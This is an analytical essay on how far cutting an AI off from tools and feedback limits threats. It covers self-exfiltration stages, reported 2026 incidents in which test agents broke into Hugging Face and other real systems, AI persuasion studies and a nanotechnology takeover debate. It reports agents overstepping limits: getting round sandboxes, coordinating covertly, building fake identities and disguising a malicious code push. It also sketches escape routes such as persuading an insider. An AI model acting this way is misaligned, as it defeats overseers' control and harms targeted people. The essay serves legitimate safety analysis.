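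The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, but the expected number among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs would be 0.2. This estimate assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to do harm, and it doesn't account for how much more damage an expert could do. Still, even a small improvement in novices' abilities could matter if it applied to hundreds of people.

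No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps experts with hands-on laboratory work. In an essay published by METR, a co-author of the Active Site trial calls for work on such studies to begin now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established protocol. Experts also differ so much that comparing two groups might reveal little. Researchers could instead ask each expert to do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without.

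An expert can also report results to the AI more usefully. A novice may say only that nothing grew, while an expert would mention which control sample failed and what he had already ruled out. The AI would learn much more from each week-long attempt, so working with an AI that can only give advice would hold back experts even less than novices.

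## Self-exfiltration: an AI copying itself out of its developer's control

In self-exfiltration, an AI copies its own weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to computers its developer doesn't control. As with an open model, the developer can't limit how people use the copy or shut it down. Taking away an AI's tools makes far more difference to self-exfiltration than to a laboratory project, which it hardly slows because a person has to do the experiments anyway.

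A spy or a dishonest employee could also steal the weights for their own reasons. In self-exfiltration, the AI makes the plan and has to carry it out alone or with help from people, who may not know they are helping.

### The stages

The ratings in the table are rough judgements about how much each stage depends on seeing results and correcting errors.

| Stage | What it involves | Need to observe and correct |
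|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | Getting access to the computers that store them | High, because every developer's network is different |
| Move them | Sending a very large file elsewhere | Moderate, because a long transfer can fail partway |
| Obtain computers | Getting the use of machines powerful enough for the model | Moderate, because the services are public but can turn a customer down |
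| Run there | Installing the software and starting the model | High at first, because a new setup rarely works immediately |
| Keep running | Paying bills, repairing faults and surviving attempts to shut the copy down | High for as long as the copy runs |

An AI can't rehearse the first stage on a copy of its developer's network, because it would have to explore the real network to learn what is there. But it could practise installing and starting a model on any similar machine. Failure is also more serious in the first stage. An AI caught looking for the weights may never get another chance, whereas one that can't start the software on a rented computer loses an hour.

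When a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them, so the first two stages are unnecessary.

### Sending a model out as text

An AI without tools can't open the file that contains its own weights. But suppose it had somehow learned to read them and could still only write text. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) takes up a trillion bytes, or a terabyte, if each parameter takes one byte. A 1,000-word answer is about 6,000 bytes. The AI would therefore need

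1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million answers

to write out the whole model. At one answer a minute, day and night, this would take over 300 years. A connection that carries a gigabit per second could move the same file in a little over two hours.

Running 10,000 conversations at once would cut the 300 years to about 12 days, but someone would still have to collect all 170 million answers and put them in order. The people receiving those answers would also presumably complain, because they would be getting strings of meaningless characters instead of help.

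A developer can get some of this protection without removing the AI's tools, by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. At 100,000 bytes per second, a terabyte takes nearly four months to leave, which gives people time to notice.

However, size makes only the weights hard to send out. A 16-character password takes up 16 bytes, and a one-sentence request for an engineer to copy a folder takes up about 100. An oracle that can only choose between "yes" and "no" would struggle to send even that request, but an ordinary chatbot can write it in a second. If the engineer complies, the whole terabyte of weights can leave over a normal connection.

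### Tests of the separate skills

AISI uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

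The models did best at obtaining money and computers, and worse at copying a model onto the computers and keeping their access. Those later tasks probably need more correction along the way. This may be one reason the models did worse at them, but AISI's results can't show whether it is the main one.

AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to get through every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. It had also seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

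An AI's chance of completing a whole sequence of tasks depends not only on its success rate at each one, but also on whether it can see its failures and retry, and whether someone detects them and stops it. As an illustration, suppose an AI has a 60% chance of success at each of four stages. With one try at each, it completes all four about 13% of the time. If it can see each failure and try once more, this rises to about 50%. If half of its first failures alert someone who stops it, the figure is about 27%.

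AISI's figures cover models up to 2025. More recent evidence comes from three sets of incidents that became known in July 2026, in which much more capable models acted on real systems without permission. All the agents had tools, and none of the incidents involved self-exfiltration.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, test agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software from an internal server but were not supposed to have direct access to the internet or to one another. On 8 July, they began using that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

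The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them. For the rest of that day, the agents mostly met obstacles. They tried to open accounts, asked for access to private datasets, and looked for ways around the company's checks when these rejected them as bots. Early the next morning, one agent got a Hugging Face server to return private information. About 11 hours later, another could run its own commands on the company's machines. The agents then took less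 than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Many agents were working at once, so this average doesn't measure how long any single agent took to try something and see the result, but results did come back quickly. The program the agents left on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds.

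A person relaying each of those actions by hand, at five minutes apiece, would need two months of work without sleep. A careful attacker could probably have skipped many of them. But Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and by then one person who started when the agents did would have relayed only about 7% of the actions.

### Repeated probing

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, described the agent's behaviour as fairly cautious and as an attempt to map out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reports many failed attempts alongside the successful ones. It also found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board the longer they worked and the harder their task was. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

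Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found cases in which an agent explored its environment, finished a task in an unintended way, and received a reward for it. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model in the attack.

The agents' activity crashed the internal server on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses they had used, replaced the server, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

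The agents also learned from one another's failures. According to Wijk and colleagues, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at their task, because the result would help the rest. One agent running short of budget passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and far more budget left. A lone attacker who fails normally loses his position, but here hundreds of agents could continue with what the failed one had discovered.

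Rapid feedback didn't help the agents with things they couldn't observe. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

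The agents were looking for information about their test. They took login details, source code and some private data, but not model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts.

Later events came closer to the first and last stages of self-exfiltration. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. In one run, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain unauthorised administrator access. An AI that can leave such material for its successors doesn't need to run continuously. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their test tasks, not to escape.

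The details of the agents' reasoning are less certain than the break-in itself. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They warn that it made mistakes and often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically.

### Live internet access in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that these involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The tests were meant to run in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access.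 Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that each of the three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that its targets were real.

In AISI's case, the agents were deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks, without their developers' usual filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No agent broke out of the isolated machine it was running on.

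In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

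A mistake in AISI's instructions led some agents to believe wrongly that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This doesn't fully explain their behavior, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it, and only narrowly.

All three sets of incidents happened in hacking tests with weakened safeguards, so they don't show how often an ordinary AI agent would do the same. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. That reduction depends on the model continuing to behave well. Removing the agents' tools would have stopped them from acting directly on other systems even if they tried.

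### What a persuaded insider could do

An advice-only channel probably reduces the threat of self-exfiltration more than any other threat covered so far. Without a willing relay, a misaligned AI would have to get people to carry out every stage, and most of a developer's staff would refuse if they understood what they were doing.

The main objection is that the AI may need to persuade only one person. An engineer with permission to copy the weights already knows where they are and how to reach them, so the AI doesn't have to explore an unfamiliar network. He can also see when a transfer fails and restart it without asking the AI. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took 17,600 actions, but they started as outsiders, so that figure is a poor guide to how much work the engineer would have to do.

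He also wouldn't have to help for long, because once a copy was running on outside computers, he could give it tools, and it could rent more machines and fix its own faults using direct feedback. An advice-only channel restricts the AI that the developer runs, but not a copy of its weights running elsewhere.

The AI could also ask for much less than a copy of itself. It might tell a busy programmer that it could finish his work faster with internet access or permission to run commands. He wouldn't have to share the AI's aims to agree, and he might not think he was doing anything wrong. That access would let the AI try things and see the results again, and it could then attempt to copy itself without further help.

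The AISI incident provides some evidence about persuasion, but it could support either side. The maintainer refused even though the agent had several fake identities, which an advice-only AI couldn't create. However, he was dealing with strangers, while a developer's employees may have used the same AI every day for months and come to trust its advice, so they might be less suspicious of a request from it.

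Detection greatly reduces the AI's chances. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading each one to do it. If it can try all of them, it has about a 5% chance of persuading at least one. If one in five of those who refuse reports the request, and a report ends all further attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5%. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real chance of persuading an employee, and it may rise as models improve.

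A developer can also set its rules so that an AI would have to persuade more than one insider to escape. It can let fewer people copy the weights, require a second person to approve each copy, and apply both rules to giving the AI tools. These measures also protect against ordinary theft. They work less well if the AI talks to both people, because an argument that persuades one may persuade the other.

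## Persuasion campaigns

An AI without tools would need a person to copy its weights, but it only has to write to that person to change their opinion. Limiting an AI to conversation therefore leaves its means of persuasion intact.

When an AI can only give advice, the main safeguard is the judgement of the person who decides whether to act on each answer. Persuasion also weakens this safeguard, because it can influence that judgement.

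### Three loops

Suppose a charity uses an AI to raise money. If a donor writes that charities waste donations, the AI can answer the objection in its next message. The charity can also test ten versions of a letter on small groups, then send the most successful one to everyone. Over a year or two, it could record who gave money after which conversation and train a model on those records.

| Loop | Loop time | Feedback it needs | Does an advice-only channel withhold it? |
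|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting within a conversation | Seconds | The person's replies | No |
| Testing messages on groups | Hours to weeks | Measured results from many people | Yes, unless someone reports them to the AI |
| Training on people's responses | Weeks or longer | Many conversations and their outcomes | Only if the developer keeps them out of training |

In a conversation, the AI gets feedback as soon as the person replies. The reply can still be misleading, since a polite donor may agree with everything and give nothing. Message testing doesn't require the AI to see any results, because a charity can count the donations from each letter and choose the one that brings in the most.

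### One message or a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it by text with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effects are differences from a control group, in percentage points on the agreement scale.

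In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a single 200-word message written by the AI. A conversation was more persuasive than a message by 41% with GPT-4o (a gain of 2.9 points) and by 52% with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). By these figures, one message moved people by about seven points, or around two-thirds as much as a conversation.

So a persuader who never gets a reply can still achieve most of the immediate effect. Feedback may not explain all of the remaining third. A conversation allows more arguments, and in these experiments the number of checkable claims was a good predictor of how much people's views changed. No participant read a single long text with as many claims as a conversation, so we can't separate the benefit of answering objections from the benefit of making more claims.

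Part of the change lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

### Personalised arguments

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the common worry that an AI will use what it knows about someone to find the argument that suits them best. Personalising added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods they tried added more than one point. They told the model what each person thought at the start and why, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used the same details to choose between possible replies.

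A persuader therefore loses little by knowing nothing about the reader beforehand, perhaps partly because people reveal a lot once they start talking.

Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence helped more, adding 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But its claims were often less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from the newer of two GPT-4o versions were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

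### Debate champions and fundraisers

Those experiments compared AI models with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with.

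| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

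Through the coaching, the debaters learned for the first time whether they had changed anyone's mind. The researchers gave them their old transcripts, marked with how far each reader's opinion had moved, and a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point. After eight hours with this material, their effect rose by about one point, but the 95% interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero, so the coaching may not have helped. Each debater had only about 20 old conversations to learn from, and one reader's change of mind is noisy evidence of what works.

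The team also limited the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. These limits reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or around 30%, making it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

The handicapped AI was less persuasive even though it still read every reply. Shorter answers might reduce persuasion more than hiding the results from the AI would. But the test changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. An adviser limited to 50 words would also be much less useful for everything else.

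In a separate experiment, researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, they increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the sums were very small and people had only just received them.

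In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the opinion questions, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell from zero. When the donation group got another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the group gave.

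### The best of ten messages

Political campaigns were testing messages on groups well before chatbots could write them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns tested 617 video ads on over 500,000 people. Each person watched either an ad or an unrelated public service video, then answered questions about the candidates.

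The average ad had a small effect, but the ads differed a good deal from one another. The standard deviation between them was about 0.51 times the average effect. Suppose a campaign has ten ads. If it sends out the first one without testing, it can expect an average result. If it could measure all ten perfectly, and their effects followed a bell curve, the best would typically lie 1.54 standard deviations above the average:

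gain = 1.54 × 0.51 ≈ 0.78

The best of ten would be about 78% more persuasive than the first. The same calculation for each set of elections gives the following effects on voting intentions, in points.

| Elections | Average ad | Standard deviation between ads | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.5 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 |

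Real tests are less accurate. Choosing the top scorer gains 55% if the typical error in an ad's score is as large as the true spread between ads, and 25% if the error is three times as large. In the 2020 presidential race, the spread was only a third of a point. Getting the error that low with a simple yes-or-no question about voting would take over 20,000 viewers per ad. Campaigns need fewer viewers if they ask people's views beforehand, but they still need many.

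Hewitt and colleagues allowed for such errors in simulations of a US Senate race. They also included the costs of testing, at $15,000 to make each ad and $2.50 per test viewer, and assumed that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 (32%) more with it. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 (61%) more with it. These gains assume that ads which do better in a survey also do better with real voters, by the same proportion, which nobody seems to have tested directly.

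An AI can write 100 messages to test almost as easily as ten. If texts vary in persuasiveness as much as these videos do, and the campaign can measure it perfectly, the best of 100 would be about 128% more persuasive than the average one.

It's less clear that an AI could choose effective ads without testing them. Hewitt and colleagues looked for features that predicted an ad's success, such as an angry tone or a speaker from the other party, and found almost none that did so consistently across elections. They didn't examine whether an AI could predict which ads would succeed.

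An AI that just gives advice would need the scores only to write a better second batch, and a campaign manager could type all ten into the chat in a minute.

### Training on people's reactions

The 2025 experiments also tested whether a model can learn from how people respond. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The system could therefore try out replies on the second model before sending one to a real person.

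The method raised the persuasiveness of two openly available Llama models by 2.3 points on average. The smaller one went from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading models that their developers had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

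A group with an open model and enough money for surveys could do the same, whatever restrictions a developer puts on its own chatbot. The group would need records that link conversations to changes of mind, and researchers can withhold those. The team behind the 2026 experiments published only 24 example transcripts because AISI's policy prohibits sharing the rest. One reason they give is that someone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train a persuasive model.

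Developers may also make a model more persuasive without meaning to. OpenAI trained the two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 study differently, and their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points, though they are thought to be the same size. That is slightly more than the gain the study estimated from 100 times as much computing power. Outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused the difference. But if a developer trains on users' ratings, and users rate an answer more highly when it convinces them, the model could become more persuasive with every update. Removing the model's tools wouldn't prevent this. The developer would have to follow something like the Scientist AI rule against rewarding a system for the effects of its answers.

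### Real audiences

In these experiments, researchers paid people who had agreed to take part. Real voters can leave the chat. They also hear from the other side, and they may discuss the subject with friends they trust more than a stranger. Field experiments on American campaigns suggest that mail, phone calls and canvassing change few if any votes in general elections.

Reach can matter more than quality. An average message shown to 2,000 people changes more minds than a message 78% more persuasive shown to 1,000.

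OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced posts that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Its operators used ChatGPT to edit a report on their plans for Facebook, which included "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". The other group produced cartoons and comments against US tariffs and technology policy.

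Unlike an advice-only AI, the operators had their own accounts, could see how people reacted and could try again whenever they liked. Even so, OpenAI found little sign of genuine engagement with either campaign, and the main problem seems to have been that very few people read the posts.

View counts can be a confusing guide to which posts work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network, in which some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the account that posted them was probably a main reason. An operator who kept only the most-viewed posts would mostly learn which accounts were popular.

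A persuasion campaign can gain more from placing an article in an established outlet than from rewriting its message. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes an operation that produced Spanish-language articles about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina. Most of the operation's Facebook pages had a few hundred followers, but some of the articles appeared on regional Argentine news sites.

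Political campaigns also get poor evidence of success. An election gives one result, months later, with many possible causes. A survey is quicker, but it may measure the wrong thing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by over ten percentage points. Across models and strategies, however, the effect on opinions did not correlate with the effect on actions. A campaign that kept the message that changed the most opinions might therefore keep one that was no better at getting people to act.

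Fraudsters get a much clearer signal, because they can see whether a target sends money. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used social media ads to send Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers then moved the conversation to Telegram, where they combined automated replies with human workers who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The scammers' records suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

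These are all operations that OpenAI caught. A more skilful campaign might escape notice, and one that quietly changed opinions might produce little measurable public engagement. The known cases are therefore better evidence that access to AI doesn't guarantee an audience than that influence operations always fail.

### Persuading without results

A malicious user can relay messages between the model and his targets by hand, which mainly limits how many people he can reach. If copying messages back and forth takes a minute per turn, a six-turn conversation takes six minutes. Reaching 100,000 people would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A script could run thousands of those conversations at once, so the limit holds only if the provider also blocks automated access.

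A misaligned AI might not have to look for an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A misaligned chatbot could write a persuasive message and adjust it as the person replied. But if it kept no memory between conversations and nobody trained it on the outcomes, it couldn't compare how well two arguments worked across a thousand readers. It would also rarely find out whether anyone had acted on what it said.

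Based on the 2025 figures, an AI that couldn't make that comparison would lose fairly little persuasive power. For leading models, using thousands of earlier reactions to choose replies added far less than a single message achieved. But that was only one method, and it learned from short conversations with survey participants. An AI that received years of feedback on people's real decisions might improve much more.

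Readers may often fail to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Fact-checking the AI's answers before people read them could catch false claims, but it wouldn't stop an AI from persuading people with a one-sided selection of true ones.

How much influence builds up over time is also unknown. Most of the effect of a single conversation had disappeared within ten months, but many people return to the same chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

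## Can a dangerous technology be designed without experiments?

An AI can write a persuasive message without learning how its earlier messages did. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every kind of thinking, could also design an entirely new technology without feedback from earlier attempts. If he is right, slowing trial and error offers very little protection, because one unsuspecting person following one set of instructions could be enough.

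Most of this dispute concerns nanotechnology, particularly molecule-sized machines that can build copies of themselves. Living cells already copy themselves, but nobody has built an artificial machine that does. The two sides disagree about whether an AI could develop one without a research programme.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets internet access and orders proteins from companies that make them on request. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. The AI then bribes or persuades someone to mix the deliveries. The mixture assembles itself into a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

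He calls this a lower bound on what such an AI could do, so showing that it would fail wouldn't refute his general claim. The scenario depends on five premises:

1. A much more intelligent AI can learn more than people do from the same evidence.
2. Existing evidence and enough computation let it predict how molecules that nobody has made will behave.
3. Ordinary companies can make the first parts, and a person who doesn't understand them can put them together.
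4. The first crude machine works well enough to build a better one, after which the AI no longer needs people.
5. Nobody notices in time to stop it.

He argues for the first premise in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, transmitting a picture at one bit per second. The picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. After three pictures, physicists have worked out a good part of the physics of the senders' universe. The people on this world eventually persuade the senders to give them internet access, and an unsuspecting helper mixes some vials for them. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people studying them.

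The story illustrates that one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore be enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. Human scientists fall far short of this limit, so Yudkowsky thinks a better reasoner could learn much more from the data we already have.

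As he acknowledges, the limit applies only to data that bears on the question, since a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The people in his story manage without a laboratory of their own, but they still rely on measurements, because they read the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments the senders had done.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so any AI that succeeds must be able to apply what it learned elsewhere instead of using rapid trial and error. His critics agree about the expense but doubt that learning elsewhere would be enough. *Contra EY* (2022) argues that his scenario relies on an unstated assumption that the AI would carry out the whole plan without the repeated failures that human inventors go through.

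*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, adds that scientists have predicted some inventions decades or even centuries before anyone built them. That is some evidence that reasoning can run far ahead of experiment. But seeing that a machine is possible takes much less knowledge than writing instructions that produce a working one.

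### The case for measurements

The most direct reply is a 2023 forum post, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. The post accepts that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some. A new kind of molecular machine would involve parts that nobody has studied, and the designer would need to know how those parts affect one another and their surroundings. Finding out would take good laboratories, a series of prototypes, and detailed reports on how each one failed.

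One of the four objections the author then answers is that engineers already build some complicated things that work the first time. A circuit board designed by an experienced engineer, for example, has a good chance of working when it is first switched on. This is possible because manufacturers have measured every component and made it behave predictably within stated limits. Nanotechnology has no comparable catalogue of parts.

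Another objection is that the AI could simulate everything, since physicists already know the laws that govern molecules. The author agrees about the laws but thinks nobody can use them to calculate the behaviour of a large system exactly. Scientists describe many complex systems with rules of thumb checked by experiment. Even when physicists say they have derived a result from basic laws, they have often left out details and relied on experiments to justify leaving them out.

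An AI might also start from living cells, which already copy themselves. The author accepts that this solves the copying problem, but the cells would still need ways to communicate, act together and take instructions from the AI. Working those out would also be a huge research project.

The last objection is that the AI could hide its experiments inside harmless work. The author thinks this could matter in the long run, but that in the short run the AI would need very specific facts about nanomachines, which unrelated studies wouldn't supply. This answer is weaker if people ask the AI to help with nanotechnology itself, because the experiments it needs would then look normal. In the comments, the author suggests it may be unwise to use such an AI in biotechnology laboratories, where it could collect a lot of relevant data and perhaps influence which experiments people run.

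The post's author expects an AI to need help from leading laboratories for at least several more years, but thinks better robots, more adaptable factories, or further research by people could change this. The author also says there are easier ways to kill people than nanotechnology, but that most would leave the AI with nobody to make its chips or run its power stations.

### What AlphaFold showed

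Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of argument had already failed once. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a protein folds, because the shape depends on a fine balance of many weak forces. He thought at the time that predicting folding was the hardest step in his scenario. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system far short of superintelligence, then learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general.

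He also pointed out that a designer has an easier task than a forecaster, because a designer can choose to work only with things that behave predictably. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of certain proteins, chosen because they fold unusually predictably.

The point about choosing easy cases is good, and the post doesn't fully answer it. A proof that most molecules are unpredictable wouldn't rule out a machine made from the few predictable ones.

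AlphaFold is weaker evidence for designing without experiments, because it learned from the results of many experiments. It was trained on a public database of about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had measured over some fifty years. Yudkowsky himself describes AlphaFold as finding patterns in an existing database of biological proteins, but no similar database exists for machines that nobody has built.

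Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than predicting what it will do. *Contra EY* noted in 2022 that AlphaFold gave one stable shape for each protein, although real proteins move and change, and that it couldn't handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that attach to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts many of those combinations, so part of this objection is out of date. According to the 2023 post, all proteins are also made from the same small set of building blocks, a simplification that might not carry over to other materials.

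One commenter pointed out that AlphaFold marks parts of its predictions as uncertain, and that errors build up as they do in any plan with many steps. If a design depends on ten predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to about 90%.

So a modest difference in accuracy can decide whether a plan usually fails or usually works. Another commenter, who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky, thinks a superintelligence would have the advantage here. The commenter argues that people depend so much on experiments because they make so many mistakes in their reasoning, and that a mind that made far fewer could go much further before it had to check. That seems right, but careful reasoning removes only the errors that come from bad reasoning, and it can't supply a number that nobody has measured.

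### Simulation instead of experiment

An attacker who copies a piece of software can practice on something identical to the target. The equivalent for nanotechnology would be a simulation of molecules, but exact simulations are feasible only for tiny systems.

The difficulty comes from the electrons, which all affect one another. To describe them exactly, a computer has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. If it divides space into K points in each of three directions, then N electrons have

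K^(3N)

possible arrangements. With only ten points in each direction, a single electron has 1,000 possible positions and two electrons have a million arrangements. For 28 electrons the number is 10^84, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A small protein has several thousand electrons.

Scientists therefore use approximations. One commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* gives the example of density functional theory, which tracks the density of electrons across space instead of following each one separately. It gives fairly accurate results for many molecules in a tiny fraction of the time an exact calculation would take.

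Approximate methods can still become very slow. Suppose a method takes a minute for 100 electrons and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, as is typical of the simpler methods. It would take about 17 hours for 1,000 electrons and nearly two years for 10,000. More accurate methods usually slow down even faster as the system grows.

The same commenter suggests several ways to trust an approximation without doing a new experiment. The AI could compare a method that takes little computation with one that takes more on small systems, prove a limit on the error, or check its results against measurements that are already on the internet. It could also do the detailed calculations only for a few basic parts. Engineers do this when they simulate a transistor in detail once, then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit.

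These suggestions are reasonable, and nobody knows how much the methods could improve. But the methods work best on things similar to what people have already measured. A method that models ordinary water accurately may still be wrong about a surface that has never existed, and the AI would have no measurement to reveal the mistake.

Designing nanotechnology without experiments would also take a lot of computing power. Another commenter argues that an AI that has escaped onto the internet faces a circular problem, because it needs huge computers to design nanotechnology but may need nanotechnology to build them. This applies less to an AI that still runs in its developer's data centre, although someone there might notice what the computers were being used for.

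### Designs that tolerate the unknown

A designer doesn't always need an accurate prediction. Commenters quote *Radical Abundance*, in which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler points out that people built bridges long before anyone could calculate the forces in them. Engineers make a wing much stronger than it should need to be, so it stays on even if their figures are somewhat wrong. A pipe delivers water to the tap even though nobody can predict how the water swirls inside it.

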